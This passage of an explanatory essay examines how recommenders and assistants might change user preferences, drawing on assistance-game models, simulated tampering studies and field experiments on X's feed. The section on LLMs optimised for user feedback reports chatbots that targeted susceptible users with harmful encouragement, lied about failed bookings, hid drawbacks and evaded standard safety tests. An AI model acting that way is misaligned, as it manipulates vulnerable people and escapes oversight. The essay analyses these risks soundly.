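A few answers can nevertheless be enough if the assistant doesn't treat them as more clicks. Suppose that a thousand evenings with videos X and Y produce 731 clicks on X and 269 on Y. At the MovieLens response rate, the viewer also answers about twelve questions on which video they would be glad to have watched. If the answers are as noisy as the clicks but follow considered value, about nine will favour Y and three X. From these answers alone, the assistant can be 99.8% sure that Y is better. If it counts them as twelve more clicks, they barely change its estimate.

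A better approach is to use the answers to correct the interpretation of the clicks. At β = 1, the clicks imply that X is ahead by log(731/269) ≈ 1.0, and the answers imply that Y is ahead by log(9/3) ≈ 1.1. The difference of 2.1 estimates X's impulse appeal, which is actually 2. The assistant could then make the same correction for other videos with similar thumbnails. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise suggest using surveys to find out when engagement is a good guide, because survey answers are too scarce to replace it. Milli and colleagues describe methods that count passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with what people say they want.

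It is uncertain whether such corrections carry over from one item to another. Chen and colleagues tried replacing a member's guess about a film with summaries of that member's earlier guesses, including guesses about similar films, and found no detectable benefit. They conclude that platforms should ask about the specific items under consideration. Impulse appeal might carry over better than personal taste, since many videos share the same hooks, but the MovieLens data can't show this.

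Answers can be biased too. The MovieLens members who were most certain tended to be too optimistic. For the same guess, the later rating was 0.40 stars lower when members were most certain than when they were least certain. People may also say they want what they think they should want. If a viewer's answers overstate the value of a worthy documentary by 2, the calculation for X applies again, and more answers will only make the assistant more certain of the wrong film.

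Asking people afterwards avoids some of these errors, because they no longer have to predict anything. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of their past month's recommendations and usage, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how well it matches their goals. Answering one question a month is much less work than answering a prompt beside every film. But a single rating for a whole month doesn't identify which recommendations were poor, and people can't judge films the service never showed them.

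Even when people accurately report what they want to see, their answers cover only what matters to them. Milli and colleagues tested a version of their simulated feed that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring those without hostility towards political opponents. This version greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. Because it reordered only tweets that readers wanted equally, it matched their stated preferences as closely as before.

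## Recommendations that change what the person wants

Clicking on a gripping thumbnail doesn't change a viewer's considered preferences, and the standard assistance game assumes that nothing else in the game does either. The players' actions change the state of the world, but the preference parameter θ stays fixed. The assistant therefore has no way to gain by changing what the person wants.

Real recommendations may well change what people like. Someone who watches comedies every night for a month may come to prefer them. If θ can change, an assistant that earns the viewer's reward each evening can increase that reward either by finding films that suit the viewer's present taste or by moving the viewer towards a taste that earns more.

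Whether this happens in practice depends on three separate claims: that the model contains an incentive to change preferences, that a trained system learns to act on it, and that recommendations change what real people want. Evidence for one does little to support the others.

### Which tastes earn more reward

Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Suppose a service has mediocre documentaries, worth 6 an evening to a viewer who wants to learn, and excellent comedies, worth 4 an evening to that viewer but 10 to one who wants to unwind. Suppose also that five evenings of comedies permanently turn a viewer who wants to learn into one who wants to unwind. If each evening is valued by the viewer's taste at the time, eight evenings of documentaries are worth 48 and eight of comedies are worth 5 × 4 + 3 × 10 = 50, so the assistant should change the viewer's taste. Over seven evenings it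 should not, because comedies are worth 40 and documentaries 42. By the viewer's original taste, the eight evenings of comedies are worth only 32.

Other tastes involve stronger feelings, which also make choices easier to predict. A person with β = 1 who values one item at 1 and another at 0 gets an average value of 0.731. If recommendations lead them to value the better item at 4, they pick it 98.2% of the time, and the measured expected value rises to 3.93, although neither item has changed. If they still picked the better item only 73.1% of the time, the expected value would be 4 × 0.731 = 2.92, so fewer errors add the other 1.00. The expected value rises only to 0.98 when measured by the original preference.

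The assistant could also make the person prefer the other item by 4. The measured value would again be 3.93, but the value under the person's original preference would be 0.02. Choices reveal only the product of β and the gap between the items, so the assistant can't tell a stronger preference from more careful choosing.

A system that maximises engagement also scores higher when users have tastes that produce more of the behaviour it records, such as clicks. A fan of short videos may click dozens of times an hour and a fan of long films only once, even if they enjoy the hour equally.

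An assistant that wrongly assumes θ is fixed won't plan to change it, but can still change it by accident. If its recommendations give a viewer a taste for comedies, it will treat the resulting clicks as evidence that the viewer wanted comedies all along.

### Whose preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover changes in what a person wants. The dynamic-reward version adds a variable θ, which includes anything that affects how the person judges outcomes, such as beliefs and emotions. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next θ together. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same person may score the same event differently at different times.

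By their definition, a system influences the person if θ develops differently than it would if the system always did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. Like observation interference, this kind of influence need not involve deception, and good teachers also influence their students in this way.

In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores the first theory at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If the assistant then does nothing, he returns to his original views. No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob, who wants the assistant never to show him such material, and the converted Bob, who wants it always to do so.

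Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Suppose the assistant gets Bob to go running, which he hates at first and then loves. Many people would call that help, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is legitimate.

The designer therefore has to decide which version of the person scores each step. The paper compares eight objectives:

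| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's current ones | Can reward changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Can block later changes of mind, and can still favour influence |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for improving on them, and can still favour influence |
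| Constrained real-time | Current ones, which must develop as they would without the system | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Ignores later harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set that the designer picks | Somebody has to pick it, and the result can still lead away from it |
| ParetoUD | All reachable ones, each compared with doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

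Under the real-time objective, converting Bob loses 100 in the first round and gains 100 in each later one, so it is worthwhile if there are at least three rounds. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come closest to this objective. Under the final objective, converting him is worthwhile even if there is only one round. The paper likens that objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people rate a language model's response after reading it.

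The initial objective protects Bob only if the assistant learns his preferences before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it learns them afterwards, it keeps him one and steers him back whenever he has doubts.

Initial preferences can also favour a change that the person will regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate being one. An assistant that scores everything by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, though by then he scores each further step at −10. The natural-shifts objective does the same, because Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone.

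Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that the real-time objective favours influence over a long enough horizon if the changed person's long-run average reward is higher than any achievable without the change. A short horizon removes this incentive but leaves out the later harm caused by clickbait, which gains attention now and loses trust afterwards. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

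ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") requires every reachable version of the person to rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which no alternative is rated higher by some versions and lower by none. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

In the two-item example, the result depends on which preferences the designer counts as "reachable". If the person can only move from a gap of 1 to a gap of 4 in favour of the same item, strengthening the preference passes, because both versions of the person benefit from fewer errors. If the person could also have come to prefer the other item by 4, the same change fails, because that version would get its favourite 1.8% of the time instead of 26.9%.

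A person may also object to having their preferences changed, whatever the result. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a change from one set of preferences to another.

### Recommenders trained on simulated users

A learning algorithm may not find an incentive that exists in a model. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) distinguish between user tampering that is learnable and user tampering that the system exploits. Tampering is learnable if the system could increase its expected reward by changing the user's opinions or preferences. The system exploits it if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation than the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on the user.

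Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with a recommender that made 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Its only inputs were how many items it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked. They simulated five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others. The simulation also included a polarising effect, based loosely on studies of social media users, in which seeing an item from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on items from their own side.

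The recommender used Q-learning, a method that learns the long-run value of each action by trial and error. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing items for a quarter of the session and mostly left-wing items for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It left centrists alone because it had no way to polarise them. Showing the strong left user a right-wing item instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. Each later left-wing item can gain up to 0.35 clicks, because the simulation caps the chance of a click at 75%.

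The recommender learned this strategy again each time the researchers retrained it, and also used it on kinds of users that were not in its training. But a crude alternative, which chose at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the source that had done best, earned a similar reward. Training therefore led to tampering here even though tampering brought little benefit.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who made Boltzmann choices from menus. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and β depended on the taste, ranging from 1 around one direction to 4 around another. Users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the service to satisfy well. A recommender could therefore get more reward by moving users towards the high-β tastes, which made their choices more predictable.

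One recommender used reinforcement learning to plan ahead, and another considered only the next choice. The planner scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted recommender. When the same choices were judged by the users' initial preferences, the planner scored −0.08 and the short-sighted recommender 1.99. The planner moved most users' preferences into one small region. The short-sighted recommender moved them in the same direction but less strongly, so a recommender can shift preferences even if it doesn't plan ahead.

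Both studies show that standard training methods can find an incentive to change preferences. They give little evidence of how often real services contain such an incentive, because the researchers designed the users so that influencing them would be rewarded. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Language models that targeted susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test with chatbots. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered therapy, bookings, politics and advice on risky decisions.

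In the therapy conversations, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but some, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also targeted these users when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

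Such behaviour is hard to detect with tests on typical users. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 50 contains one on average. The chatbot trained with that share of gameable users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when the examples made up to 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk people out of booking.

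When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

The therapy results are about finding people who already have an exploitable weakness. The conversations about risky decisions come closer to influencing preferences. Simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful had a good experience if they tried it, and then rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead.

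Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger models of the Gemma-2 family, but their experiments included no real users. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer planning makes the problem worse. For evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead evaluators about whether answers were correct.

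### Experiments on real feeds

Simulated users can't show that recommendations change real people, because a program determines how they react. The same caution applies when language models play the users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such users saw only action and horror films and came to rate those genres more highly, but this may just reproduce a pattern from the models' training data.

The best recent field evidence comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction.

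According to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing*, those of the 4,965 participants who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. The experiment found no significant effect on party identification or hostility between the parties.

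Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People had begun to follow conservative activists while using the algorithmic feed, and they kept following them after it was switched off. According to La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador*, 76% of participants already used the algorithmic feed before the experiment. The evidence for a shift therefore comes from the remaining 24%, who may differ from other users.

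Other experiments point in different directions:

- Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, increased or decreased the amount of hostile political content in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Seeing more of it immediately made people sadder and angrier. The News Minute reports that reducing such content shifted feelings towards political opponents by more than two points on a 100-point scale.
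- *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which showing people less content from like-minded sources did not measurably change their attitudes.
- Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects, as Gauthier and colleagues note.

Ranking can therefore change some opinions and feelings, at least for a while. In the dynamic-reward model, θ covers both an opinion about Ukraine and a taste in films, though the two are different. None of these experiments tested whether an algorithm favoured certain posts because they changed people. X's algorithm could have moved opinions simply because conservative posts attracted more engagement.

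A lasting change in behaviour doesn't prove a lasting change in preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender adjusted their feeds in response, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The evidence linked this persistence to the recommender's adjustment, not just to persuasion. Similarly, someone who follows new accounts on X will see different posts for months even if their tastes stay the same.

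### Penalties, neutral feeds and consent

Carroll and colleagues propose penalising a recommender for the shifts it causes in a user's preferences. Their objective adds two terms to engagement, which score the chosen items by the user's initial preferences and by the preferences the user would have developed with a feed of random items. They call the changes that would occur with the random feed natural preference shifts.

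With equal weight on all three terms, the planner's choices scored 6.21 by initial preferences, up from −0.08, and 4.57 by the random-feed preferences, up from −1.09. This improvement isn't surprising, since the training directly rewarded both scores. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%, which a commercial service would probably not consider small.

A real service can't observe preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past menus and choices. A penalised recommender trained on this model did almost as well on the sum of the three scores, with 15.52 instead of 16.05. But the model underestimated the damage done by an unpenalised recommender, giving it a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The method also assumes a known rule for how people choose. It still worked with the one incorrect rule the researchers tried, but a serious error in the assumed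 rule could make a person's mistake look like a new preference, or the reverse.

A penalty also needs a baseline, an account of how the person's preferences would have developed without the recommender's influence. The simplest choice is the person's initial preferences, but using them would mean penalizing all personal growth as damage. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently. A recommender tied to an old model of this user would keep showing them hardly any political content.

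A random feed allows for some change, but it isn't neutral. If 80% of a catalogue is comedy, a month of random recommendations is mostly comedy. A chronological feed gives more space to whoever posts most often.

In the experiment on X, the result also depended on which feed people started with. Switching the algorithm on had a political effect, but switching it off had no apparent one, so a researcher who tested only the second change would wrongly conclude that the algorithm had no political effect. People who have used an algorithmic feed for years are still influenced by it after they move to a chronological one, partly through the accounts they follow.

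The comparison also depends on what the researcher measures. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) finds that a chronological feed makes the debate on a platform less segregated, because users spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow. Measures of each person's attitudes can miss this. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, adds that people learn from the ranking what kind of post spreads and change what they write. Switching one user to a chronological feed leaves the supply of posts unchanged, so it doesn't show what the platform would be like without the algorithm.

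One could also ask people whether they want to be influenced. Many do, such as those who want to enjoy healthier food. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If the assistant has spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health, she will sincerely approve of the result.

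Asking people for consent only after their preferences have changed therefore lets the influence that changed them also produce their approval. Asking beforehand avoids this, but people can't always foresee how they will feel. Derek would agree to become a poet but wouldn't approve afterwards. Requiring consent both before and after would rule out his career as well as Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories. It would allow Bob to take up running only if, while he still hated running, he wanted to become someone who likes it, which is a preference about his own preferences.

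Consent protects susceptible people least, because they are the most likely to approve of something that harms them. In the therapy conversations, the gameable users gave the harmful advice a thumbs-up. A service that relies on consent would need evidence of harm that doesn't depend on the user's approval, and somebody would have to decide what counts as harm.

Stray and colleagues favour giving users direct control over how a recommender applies their values. A viewer could then ask for more documentaries to acquire a taste for them, and cancel the request later. The service should still show some other films, because a viewer who sees only documentaries has little to compare them with when deciding whether to continue.
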